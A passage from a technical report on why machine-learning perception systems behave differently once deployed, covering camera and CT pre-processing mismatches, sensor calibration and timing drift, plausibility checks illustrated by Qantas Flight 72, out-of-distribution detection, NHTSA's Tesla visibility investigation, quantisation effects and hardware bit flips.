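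Even a loss of one point may matter. A mismatch affects every image of an approach, so the extra misses may well fall on the same few signs.

The camera can also change a model's output. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images were classified differently on different mobile devices, partly because of file compression and image signal processing. Replacing the fixed image processor with a trained one does not remove the problem. *UniISP* (2026), a trained processor, was trained on Sony images and tested on low-light Nikon images. Detection scored 32.1 points, 2.1 points below a raw-data baseline trained on Nikon images.

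Testing a model on its original data may not reveal that the pre-processing is wrong for a new device. In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) took a network that measures fetal heads in hospital ultrasound images and applied it to images from a cheap handheld probe. The network takes wide images, but the probe produces tall ones, so resizing them without keeping their proportions squeezed the head by a factor of about 2.3 in one direction. Across 18 patients, the average difference from the hospital's own measurement was 49 millimetres, for heads with an average circumference of 312 millimetres. Keeping the proportions, and then cropping around the head for a second pass, reduced the difference to 16 millimetres. The hospital images already had the right proportions, so both ways of resizing give the same result on them,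 and testing on those images could not have exposed the error.

### One scan, two reconstructions

In computed tomography (CT), a scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and software reconstructs an image from them. A setting called the kernel determines how sharp and how noisy the image is. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) tested whether a commercial software product recognised lung scans with a "risk-dominant" nodule, the one that decides how doctors follow up the patient. They ran it on the same 300 scans reconstructed with different kernels. Two radiologists had found such a nodule in 111 of the scans.

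The software identified 86 of the 111 scans (a sensitivity of 77.5%) with a medium-soft kernel and 35 (31.5%) with a sharp kernel, although the patients, the X-ray measurements and the model were the same.

The software detected almost as many of the radiologists' 111 nodules with the sharp kernel (91) as with the medium-soft one (97), and chance could explain the difference. But it labelled many of them as calcified in the sharp images, and calcified nodules do not count as risk-dominant. This explains 58 of the 76 scans it missed. A developer who tested only detection would have concluded that the kernel was unimportant.

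The comparison somewhat favours the medium-soft kernel, because the radiologists also judged nodule type on medium-soft images. They had no tissue samples to settle the diagnosis. Coreline Soft, which makes the software, is among the authors' affiliations, though a vendor has little reason to exaggerate this weakness. The sharp kernel was a legitimate setting that the study's radiologists used to measure nodule volume, but it was not suited to classifying nodules by type.

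Evidence from breast screening is harder to interpret but comes from a larger programme. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 women. The system recommended recalling 10.9% of women for further tests with images from a newer scanner model and 6.3% with images from an older model by the same manufacturer. The two scanners were used on different women, so the equipment may not explain the whole gap. When the team later ran the system alongside normal screening at two services, its recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, and they had to reset its threshold after about two weeks.

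### Misalignment in space and time

A camera that has turned left or right by an angle θ misplaces an object at distance *r* by about *r* × tan θ. At 60 metres, an error of 0.5° shifts the object by 0.52 metres, enough to move a cyclist into or out of the car's lane. A time error Δ*t* misplaces an object by *v* × Δ*t*, where *v* is its speed relative to the sensor. At 20 metres per second, an error of 50 milliseconds shifts the object by one metre. The effect of the angular error grows with distance and that of the timing error with speed, so a test at low speed and short range, such as in a car park, can miss both.

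Tilt can be worse for systems that estimate distance from the point where an object touches the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, a point 60 metres away lies 1.43° below the horizon. If the camera tilts by 0.5° and the software does not correct for it, the calculated distance becomes about 44 or 92 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

Such errors can develop after the vehicle leaves the factory. Engineers typically measure a camera's position relative to a lidar once and then treat it as constant, but according to *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), vibration, heat cycles and mounting tolerances shift it in real vehicles. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes 0.5° as a realistic drift. With that error in the camera's orientation, the paper's detector kept 96.7% of its normal score, or 98.1% with a module that corrects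 the alignment.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because the lidar in the test remained perfectly aligned. The score also comes from the nuScenes benchmark, which averages over four position tolerances from 0.5 to 4 metres. Placing an object half a metre from its true position therefore lowers the score only slightly, even if the error puts the object in the wrong lane.

Other models depend more heavily on calibration. *MapLightning* (2026) reports an experiment that added errors to the calibration values of a model that draws road maps from camera images. The model's score fell from 26.7 points to 12.8 under the largest rotation errors and to 7.5 under the largest shifts. MapLightning's own model does not use the calibration values, so its score stayed at 35.3. But the experiment changed only those values. When a real camera turns in its mount, the images change while the stored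 values stay the same. A model that has learned the usual camera position from its training images may then draw the road in the wrong place, and this test could not detect that error.

A camera and a lidar can also be aligned with each other but misaligned with the vehicle. *FlowCalib* (2026) distinguishes the alignment between sensors, which mainly affects detection and fusion, from the alignment of a sensor with the vehicle, which affects planning and driving. If the two sensors share a bracket and it bends, comparing one with the other does not reveal their misalignment with the vehicle.

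Timing needs the same care even when hardware triggers the sensors together. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) compared several delays between the cameras and lidars in a roadside installation. Alignment was best at 30 milliseconds in one comparison and at 65 in another. Using one delay in place of the other would misplace an object moving at 20 metres per second by 0.7 metres.

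Large timing offsets between sensors severely degrade detection. *AsyncBEV* (2026) reports that the performance of two camera-lidar detectors fell dramatically as the offset grew to half a second. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a delay of a single lidar frame reduced detection scores by up to 88.5%. That is a worst case in which an attacker causes the delay, so it is little evidence of how often such delays occur in ordinary vehicles.

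### Does training on varied input solve the problem?

Developers often propose to train the model on images with different resizing methods, colours, blur and angles, so that it learns to ignore the differences. This works well for a known set of software variants. *SysNoise* reports that when ResNet-50 was trained with one common resizing method, its accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 76.6% across six methods. Training with randomly mixed methods narrowed the range to between 75.8% and 76.4%, although accuracy with the original method fell by about 0.4 percentage points.

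The benefit doesn't reliably extend to differences outside the training mix. In the same study, training with general-purpose image variation made ResNet-50 more robust to other decoders but not to other resizing methods. Most of the classifiers Qiu and colleagues tested had been trained with variations such as random rotation and flipping, but still lost 21–39% when the image lay on its side. Ceccarelli and Secci's simulated car had been trained with blur and noise, yet both still caused some of its worst failures. The training may have helped somewhat, since Ceccarelli and Secci didn't test a version without it.

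There are also problems that no training can fix. A model cannot recover a sign that resizing has erased. A single camera image may not show that the camera has turned by half a degree or that the image is 50 milliseconds old. Training with random offsets can make a model more tolerant of them, as it did in *AsyncBEV*, though to different degrees in the two detectors. This tolerance does not ensure that the model locates an object correctly when the offset is unknown.

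Correcting the pre-processing can be more effective than retraining the model. Gao and colleagues removed two thirds of the error with better resizing. They also retrained their network on up to 27 images from the handheld probe, but it never performed significantly better than the unmodified network, and retraining on two images made it worse.

Pre-processing is also easier to verify than the model. It is mostly ordinary software with a correct output for every input, so engineers can run the same raw recording through the training and deployed chains and compare the results number by number. A tool by Qiu and colleagues does this and reduces the code for such a check from 25 lines to four. Engineers first have to specify the colour order, value range, proportions, resizing method and software version. If hardware differences make exact equality impossible, they can set a tolerance and test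 the model on inputs that vary within it. Training the model on these variants can also help.

The physical part of the chain needs measurements. For *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi-site lung cancer screening*, Jordan and Misseldine (2025) scanned phantoms (test objects with known properties) on six scanner models from three manufacturers. They measured the sharpness and noise that each reconstruction kernel produced and used the results to match the kernels to a common reference.

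In a vehicle, the permitted error in an object's position sets the limits on calibration and timing errors. If an object 60 metres away may be at most 0.3 metres out of place, and calibration and timing may each contribute half of that, the camera may be rotated sideways by at most 0.14°, and the timing may be off by at most 7.5 milliseconds at 20 metres per second. The drift that *MambaFusion* calls realistic is more than three times the permitted angle. Besides a calibration check at the factory, the vehicle therefore has to detect drift and dirt while it is in use.

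## Plausibility checks on sensor data and model output

A plausibility check is a software rule that tests whether a value is possible, given physics, the value's own history or other data. Such checks can catch some faulty sensors. On an Airbus A330, for example, the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) normally lies between 1° and 10°, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. If a sensor reports 50° while the aircraft cruises in level flight, the sensor is almost certainly wrong.

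### Possible, confident or familiar

Suppose the camera on the taxiing aircraft freezes and keeps sending the same image of an empty taxiway. The sign detector reports no sign, perhaps with a high confidence score, because the image contains none. The image also resembles the training data, so an out-of-distribution detector, which tests for that resemblance, accepts it. A working camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, because its sensor adds random noise, so a check for identical images finds the fault almost at once.

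Conversely, a model may give a low confidence score to a possible scene, such as one with a pedestrian whose carnival costume looks unlike anything in the training data. Confidence is also a weak safeguard because the model computes it from the same input as its answer, so whatever distorts the answer can also distort the score.

Voting uses a fixed rule to select or combine the results of several channels. It accepts an impossible value if enough channels agree on it, whereas a plausibility check can reject a value from a single channel.

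Many units also test themselves and attach a validity flag to their data. When a unit on the A330 detects its own failure, it can mark its output as invalid, and the other computers then ignore that output. The flag reflects only what the self-test found, so an absurd value can still arrive marked as valid.

### Five kinds of check

The rules below are illustrations, and the limits in them would differ from one system to the next.

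| Check | Example of a rule | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Reject an angle of attack below −10° or above 30° | A reading of 8° when the true angle is 2° |
| Rate of change | Reject a taxiing speed that falls by more than 1 metre per second within a tenth of a second | A sensor that drifts slowly away from the true speed |
| Stuck value | Reject the camera if five successive images are identical in every pixel | A smeared lens, because the images still change |
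| Physical model | Reject a detected pedestrian whose distance and size in the image imply a height above 2.5 metres | A pedestrian the detector has overlooked |
| Cross-sensor | Raise an alarm if the radar tracks an object for half a second where the camera shows a free road | An error that both sensors share, such as a bent common bracket |

The limits are hard to choose because they have to reject implausible values but include every state the aircraft can get into, even the dangerous ones. The A330's air data units can output angles of attack from −40° to +90°, so a check against the unit's own range would accept 50°. A check against the normal range of 1° to 10° would reject correct data when the aircraft is close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift, which is when the data matter most. The rate of change needs a limit too. The taxiing aircraft in Pai's example decelerates at 6 metres per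 second squared, or 0.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so a limit of 1 metre per second over the same interval leaves some room for measurement noise.

A physical model can also check the output of a trained model. If a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, a detected pedestrian who is 300 pixels tall and 40 metres away would have to be about seven metres tall. The detector has probably found a figure on a billboard, or the distance estimate is wrong.

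Checks on an object's size or position work only if the detector reports the object, so they can't catch a pedestrian it misses. The software can still notice the miss if the detector found the pedestrian a moment earlier, because people don't suddenly disappear from an open road, or if a second sensor has found him independently. Checks on a model's output are therefore much better at catching false alarms than misses, and for emergency braking misses are usually the greater danger.

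If two sensors disagree, comparing them shows that one is wrong, but not which. The comparison can also miss a fault in a part they share. Each angle-of-attack sensor on the A330 has two independent electrical outputs, which the air data unit compares before using either. Both outputs measure the position of the same vane in the airflow, so if the vane jams, they will agree on the wrong angle.

Software needs a timer to detect a sensor that sends nothing, because there is no value to test. Some of the A330's air data units had a fault known as "dozing", in which the unit stopped sending data for the rest of the flight. A unit that keeps sending wrong data can do more harm than one that stops. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009) notes that losing one unit's data is not normally significant for the flight, because the aircraft has three.

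### After a check fails

When a check rejects a value, the system has to act without it. It can keep using the last good value, switch to another source, continue with fewer functions, or stop.

Holding the last value suits a brief disturbance, but the surroundings can change while the value is held. A car at 20 metres per second travels 24 metres in 1.2 seconds, and a pedestrian can step off the kerb in that time.

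Switching to another source gives fresh data, but that source may be less accurate or have the same fault. If the two sources differ, the switch also makes the value jump, and a controller may respond with a sudden command. On the A330, the pilots can switch either of their main displays to the third air data unit, but they first have to work out which display is wrong.

A system that degrades, or carries on with fewer functions, usually gives a human more to do. The A330's flight computers normally keep the aircraft within safe limits of angle, speed and load. After certain failures they switch to a mode without protection against high angles of attack, and after further failures they switch to one with none of these protections. The autopilot can also disconnect when the air data units disagree. The crew then has to fly by hand with less protection while dealing with the fault.

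Many factory machines can stop safely, but a car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

The designers also have to decide when the system may use the sensor again. If it does so too soon, the same fault can return. If it never does, a brief disturbance keeps a working sensor out of use for the rest of the journey.

### Qantas Flight 72

A rule for readmitting a sensor's data caused a well-documented failure of a plausibility check in aviation, though no AI was involved. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Singapore to Perth. The final report, ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which began to send spikes, or brief wrong values, on all its measurements. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received numerous warnings, most of them false.

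Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

The computers received three values for the angle of attack, one from each unit. They normally used the average of the first two and compared all three for consistency. If either of the first two deviated significantly from the others, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. According to FlightGlobal, this was the most recent valid value, and the computers treated a spike that came after the 1.2 seconds as valid data. With made-up but realistic angles, the sequence runs as follows:

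1. The true angle is 2°, and the first unit sends a spike of 50°. The computers notice the deviation and hold the earlier value of 2°.
2. The spike ends, but the computers go on using the held value until the 1.2 seconds are over.
3. The first unit sends another spike of 50° just as the hold expires. The computers accept it and average it with the second unit's 2°, which gives 26°.
4. An angle of 26° would mean that the aircraft was about to stall, so the computers push the nose down to prevent it.

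The other two units worked normally throughout the flight, so the computers had two correct values out of three when they acted on the wrong one.

Many of the spikes occurred because the unit's processor put one measurement's value under another's label, so an altitude, for instance, could arrive as an angle of attack. The unit flagged its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid, but it sent the air data, including the angle of attack, as valid because none of its self-tests could detect this kind of error.

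Investigators never established what triggered the fault. They exposed the unit to rapid changes in temperature and vibration, tested a similar unit against electromagnetic interference at about 2.5 times the design level, and flew the same aircraft for nearly 11 hours, including two hours near a naval radio station. None of these tests revealed a relevant fault. Engineers can't list every cause of bad data in advance, so a check that recognises bad data by their effect is valuable.

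Airbus had developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, system safety assessment, tests and simulations did not expose the flaw. The ATSB concluded that these processes had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes. The check handled a single spike correctly, so a test could reveal the flaw only by injecting a second spike about 1.2 seconds after the first.

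Service experience was no better at revealing the flaw, which had affected an aircraft's flight path only this once in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. ATSB classified the effect as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and found the rate acceptable for that class, for which certification guidance generally sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But a single event gives only a rough estimate, and the usual statistics for rare events allow a true rate of up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence.

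Airbus first told crews to switch off a faulty unit by hand, and had to amend the instructions twice within three months. It then changed the software. According to the ATSB's notice on the flaw, the new rule still averages the first two values but no longer holds a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. The software also monitors each angle for oscillation and, if it finds a problem, rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

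### From air data to trained models

The timing flaw could just as easily occur in software around a trained model. A tracker that bridges gaps in detection, such as the one Wang and colleagues used in their stop-sign tests, also holds an old value. Besides deleting detections at random, as they did, testers should vary the length, spacing and repetition of the gaps, and include spacings that match the software's time limits.

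Airbus's solution for the A330 is harder to apply to AI models. Three units on the aircraft measure the same physical quantity, so Airbus could change the rule to prevent wrong data from any one of them from affecting the result. A model output such as "there is no person in the lane" has no normal range to check it against, and it often depends on only one camera and one model.

A trained model's errors are also much more frequent. The air data unit failed in this way three times in over 128 million operating hours, whereas Pai's sign detector may miss a sign in one image out of ten. It makes sense to reject the air data unit for the rest of the journey, but rejecting the sign detector after a few inconsistent answers could shut it down on its first approach. A check on a trained model has to tolerate ordinary errors and still react to dangerous ones, which makes its threshold much harder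 to set.

### Eleven false alarms an hour

A check that runs on every image can raise frequent false alarms even if its error rate is low. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers 108,000 an hour. If the check rejects one good image in 10,000, it raises about 11 false alarms an hour. To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, it could reject only about one good image in 108 million.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several rejections in a row before raising an alarm. If the errors were independent, a rule that required three would raise a false alarm about once in nine million hours. It would delay the alarm by only two images, or a fifteenth of a second. But errors in successive images are correlated, as they are for the sign detector, so the rule reduces false alarms by far less than this estimate suggests.

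Most alarms will be false if real faults are rare. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 10,000 hours. At 11 false alarms an hour, the driver would get 110,000 false alarms for every real one, and would have stopped paying attention long before the real alarm came.

The benefit of a check depends on its diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous fault rate that it detects. With a fault rate λ and a coverage *c*, the rate of undetected faults is:

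λ_undetected = (1 − *c*) × λ

If dangerous faults occur at 10⁻⁵ per hour and a plausibility check catches 90% of them, undetected faults still occur at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Reducing that rate to 10⁻⁷ per hour requires catching 99%. Two checks that each catch 90% of faults catch 99% together only if the second catches 90% of the faults the first misses. A range check and a rate-of-change check don't meet this condition for a slowly drifting sensor, because both can miss the drift for a long time.

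The formula also assumes that the response always works. If it fails with probability *q*, because it comes too late or creates a hazard of its own, the remaining rate is:

λ_remaining = (1 − *c* + *c* × *q*) × λ

If a check has 90% coverage and the response fails one time in ten, 19% of the original rate remains, almost twice the 10% that would remain if the response always worked.

Coverage also depends on how often each fault occurs. A check that detects nine kinds of fault out of ten has low coverage if most faults are of the tenth kind. The estimate is reliable only if the list of faults it is based on is complete, and the list for the A330 did not include mislabelled air data.

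A less sensitive check raises fewer false alarms but misses more real faults, so the right setting depends on the harm each kind of error does. Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, but it isn't always a serious hazard. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ended that inquiry because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. That finding covers one fleet and would not justify a check that triggered braking eleven times an hour.

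### Out-of-distribution detection in safety arguments

Engineers can check an angle against its possible range, but they cannot define such a range for street scenes. Out-of-distribution detection instead compares each image with the training data, and if the image differs too much, the system treats the model's output as unreliable.

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, is an early worked example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for the system's machine-learning component in a deliberately minimal operating domain. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds images well if they resemble its training data and badly if they don't, so a large difference between the original and the copy indicates an unfamiliar input.

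When SMIRK rejects an input in this way, it does not brake. This prevents needless emergency stops for strange objects, and it is defensible because SMIRK assists a human driver, who can still brake. The same safety argument would not apply to a driverless car with the same detector, where failing to brake could kill a pedestrian who merely looks unusual.

A safety case normally claims that a system is safe only within its operating domain, so the system needs a way to detect when it has left that domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed how such detectors can support the claim. They distinguish the operating domain from the region that the model has learned, using the example of a traffic sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is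 inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from the few training images that show it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it.

Some of these cases are harder to detect than others. The Chinese sign may look unfamiliar enough to trigger an alarm, but it may also resemble a European one. The hardest case is a sign that was in the training data but the model never learned, because a detector that tests only for resemblance to that data has no basis for rejecting it.

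Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, a common problem in which the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. For example, when a model trained on daytime images is used at night, a stop sign is still a stop sign, but the pixels are different. The causes they list include blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, software errors that mix up Celsius and Fahrenheit, more fog than the designers expected, and training data that left out situations too dangerous to record. The right response to an alarm may therefore be to clean a lens, correct the code, slow the car or build a new training set, and engineers can't determine which from the detector alone.

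The review recommends deciding before release what the system does immediately after an alarm, how engineers assess its impact and how they correct the cause. Out-of-distribution detection can also serve as an acceptance criterion during development.

Researchers often compare out-of-distribution detectors at a setting that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. At 30 images a second, a detector with this setting would reject 5,400 images an hour on an ordinary drive. A detector that does well in such a comparison can therefore be unusable in a car unless its designers choose a setting that rejects far fewer familiar images, but it will then also miss more of the unfamiliar ones.

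An out-of-distribution detector measures how familiar an input is, which is only a proxy for whether the model's output is correct. The sign detector may classify a sign correctly in an unfamiliar snowstorm and miss one on a sunny day like thousands in its training set. An out-of-distribution detector therefore supports the claim that the system detects when it leaves known conditions, but provides little evidence that the model is right within them.

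### Degraded cameras in Tesla's driving software

An investigation in the United States concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which has to detect when its camera images are too poor to rely on. The system steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software called degradation detection, which is meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

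NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which can precede a recall request. By then the case covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is consistent with the same glare or dust impairing both the driving software and the check on it, though NHTSA has not established the cause.

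Coverage figures for such a system should count only the alerts that leave the driver enough time to react. Pai allows a pilot three seconds to react, and a car at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time.

Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. This fraction doesn't measure the update's coverage, because the nine cases exclude drives on which a timely warning prevented a crash. The list may also be incomplete, since NHTSA thought the limits Tesla described in its data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

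On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a technical remedy called "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claimed that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Better processing of the sensor's raw signal could plausibly help with glare, but it cannot restore light that fog or dust blocks before it reaches the lens.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures needed to assess any such check: correct detections, false alarms and misses, the thresholds, and the time from an obstruction's first appearance to the alert. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise. NHTSA requested training and test data for two versions of the check, which suggests that Tesla uses a trained model for it. If so, the check needs the same kind of evidence as the driving model.

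NHTSA also asked whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking had increased missed detections, and why Tesla had changed the colour of the degradation alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook real warnings.

In its July letter, NHTSA still called the defect "alleged". Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

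## Running the model: numerical changes, hardware faults and missed deadlines

Even with correctly prepared input, a model can give a different answer in the product than in the laboratory. Developers usually train and test it on a workstation with powerful graphics processors (GPUs). The product has a smaller, cheaper chip, so engineers convert the model into a form that this chip can run quickly. The converted model doesn't calculate exactly the same numbers as the one the developers tested. The chip can also corrupt a calculation or finish it too late for the answer to be useful.

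### From the laboratory model to the converted model

The largest numerical change usually comes from lower precision. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits. Many chips run faster with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Quantisation replaces each number *x* with an integer *q* and a scale *s* that many numbers share:

*q* = round(*x* / *s*), so that *x* ≈ *s* × *q*

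With a scale of 0.05, the number 1.23 becomes the integer 25, which stands for 1.25. The integers from −128 to 127 cover the range from −6.4 to 6.35, and the software clips anything outside that range to the nearest limit. A smaller scale reduces the rounding error but clips more values. To choose the scale, engineers run a few hundred calibration images through the model and record the values in each layer.

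A compiler translates the network into instructions for the chip. It may merge steps or reorder additions to make the network run faster, but reordering can change the result because the chip rounds after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. The rounding rules and default settings of software libraries cause further differences.

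### Equal accuracy, different answers

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four common tools to find out how often conversion changes an answer. Four of the models were image classifiers, each tested on 7,854 images, and the fifth was a language model tested on 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the original model's answer on every input, so differences between compilers and libraries alone did not change any answers. One tool, TensorRT, rounds some 32-bit numbers to a shorter format by default, and this changed nine of one network's 7,854 answers.

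Conversion to 8-bit integers had much larger effects:

| Model | Conversion tool | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| EfficientNet B0 | ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 |
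| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

Any accuracy test would expose the two EfficientNet conversions. The ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 would probably pass one, although about 320 of its answers changed. Accuracy conceals these changes because many of them cancel out. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running language models at 4-bit precision, gives the relation:

change in accuracy = (errors corrected − errors introduced) / number of inputs

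In this case, conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, a net loss of 12 correct answers in 7,854, or 0.15 percentage points. About a hundred other answers changed from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy would also be a poor way to identify the most faithful conversion, because for ResNet-50 the ONNX Runtime version lost the least accuracy but changed more answers than either the LiteRT or the ExecuTorch version.

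Compressing a language model can also change individual answers while barely affecting overall accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that most compressed versions kept their accuracy within 1% of the original's, but 3–8% of answers from a model with 70 billion parameters changed at 4-bit precision. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), 5.0% of answers from the 8-bit copy of a small model differed from the original's, while accuracy was 49.5% for the copy and 49.6% for the original.

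Swapping old errors for an equal number of new ones can make a system less safe, because the new errors may be more harmful. The swap also undermines evidence gathered from the original model. If engineers have shown that the original model handles a list of dangerous scenes, they have to run the converted model on the same scenes before they can claim that the product handles them.

Conversion mostly changes answers that were close decisions. In a typical case, the original ResNet-50 gave a dog a 0.14 probability of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel, and the converted version reversed the order. For DeiT, 84% of the changes with LiteRT fell in the tenth of the images where the original's top two answers were closest. This could be a problem for the taxiing aircraft's sign detector. If low sun makes a sign barely detectable, all twelve images of the approach may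 be close decisions, and conversion could make the detector miss the sign in many of them.

The choice of calibration images can also change the model's outputs. Rane built the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50 twice, with a different set of 256 calibration images each time, and the two builds disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. A supplier that repeats the conversion with new calibration images has therefore made a different model, even if the network and the tool are the same.

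Close decisions also allow a quick test that uses few images. Before any conversion, Rane selected the 200 training images on which each original model's decision was closest, then flagged a converted version if any of those answers changed. The test flagged all 40 converted image models that changed at least 0.5% of answers in the full test, and none that changed no answers. The evidence comes from a preprint on classifiers, and the tools for phones ran on desktop processors. A manufacturer would have to repeat the test with its own detector on the product's chip, and would still need to run the full safety tests there.

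### How a flipped bit spreads or dies out

Once the converted model is running, the hardware can change a number. High-energy particles sometimes strike a chip and flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers call this a soft error because it does no lasting damage to the chip. If the program finishes normally but with a wrong result, the failure is called silent data corruption. There is no error signal because the corrupted number is usually still a valid number, and an unprotected chip has no second copy to compare it with.

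The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In a common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives 32,768.

A small error often disappears before it reaches the network's output. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so an error in a number that stays negative is lost. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest number in each group, which removes errors in the others, and some normalisation layers average a wrong number with its neighbours. An error that produces a very large number is more likely to pass through these steps and dominate the sums in later layers.

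Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, were among the first to measure how hardware faults affect a neural network's output. They simulated an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, and flipped single bits while it ran four image classifiers. One flip caused a truck to be classified as a bird. Only flips in the high-order bits were dangerous. The accelerator keeps some numbers in small memories and reads them many times, so a single flip there can corrupt many calculations. Some of these memories raised the accelerator's failure rate by more than a factor of 100.

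Most bit flips are harmless, however. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), collects results from several teams. The probability that a fault changed the output ranged from about 0.09% for a driving network to 1.6% for an older classifier using 32-bit numbers. When the same classifier used 16-bit numbers, which have a much smaller range, the probability fell to 0.28%. Lower precision can therefore make a network less sensitive to flipped bits, even though the conversion itself changes some answers. The teams injected faults in different ways, so their results are only roughly comparable.

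Even if each fault is unlikely to change the output, a chip may still fail too often. For functions in the strictest class of ISO 26262, the chip that runs the network may have at most 10 failures from soft errors per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If soft errors struck a chip 10,000 times per billion hours and 0.3% of them changed the output, there would be 30 failures in that time, three times the limit. In the 2017 experiments, the failure rate of the unprotected accelerator was orders of magnitude above the limit. The networks and the chip design are old, so that result is a good reason to analyze each new chip but a poor guide to its failure rate.

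How long a fault lasts also affects how dangerous it is. A flip in an intermediate result normally spoils one image, which the aircraft's rule of six detections in twelve can tolerate. A flip in a weight, one of the numbers the model learned in training, lasts until the software reloads the model, so it can cause misses in every image of one approach and the next.

Faults in real chips also cause more varied errors than single flipped bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes over three million simulator hours of testing faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU. The faults produced infinities, zeros, flipped bits and "not a number", a special code for an undefined result. Most of the bit-flip corruptions changed more than one bit. Tests that flip only single bits therefore miss many of the errors a faulty GPU can produce.

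"Not a number" is dangerous in a detector because every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. If the score for a sign is "not a number", the test "score greater than 0.5" fails, and the software reports no sign. An explicit check for such values takes very little computation.

### Protection and its costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, typically 8 for every 64 bits of data. The hardware uses them to repair one flipped bit or detect two. This takes an eighth more memory, plus some time and energy. The extra bits protect stored numbers such as the weights, but not the arithmetic. If a multiplier produces a wrong result, the memory stores that result with check bits that match it.

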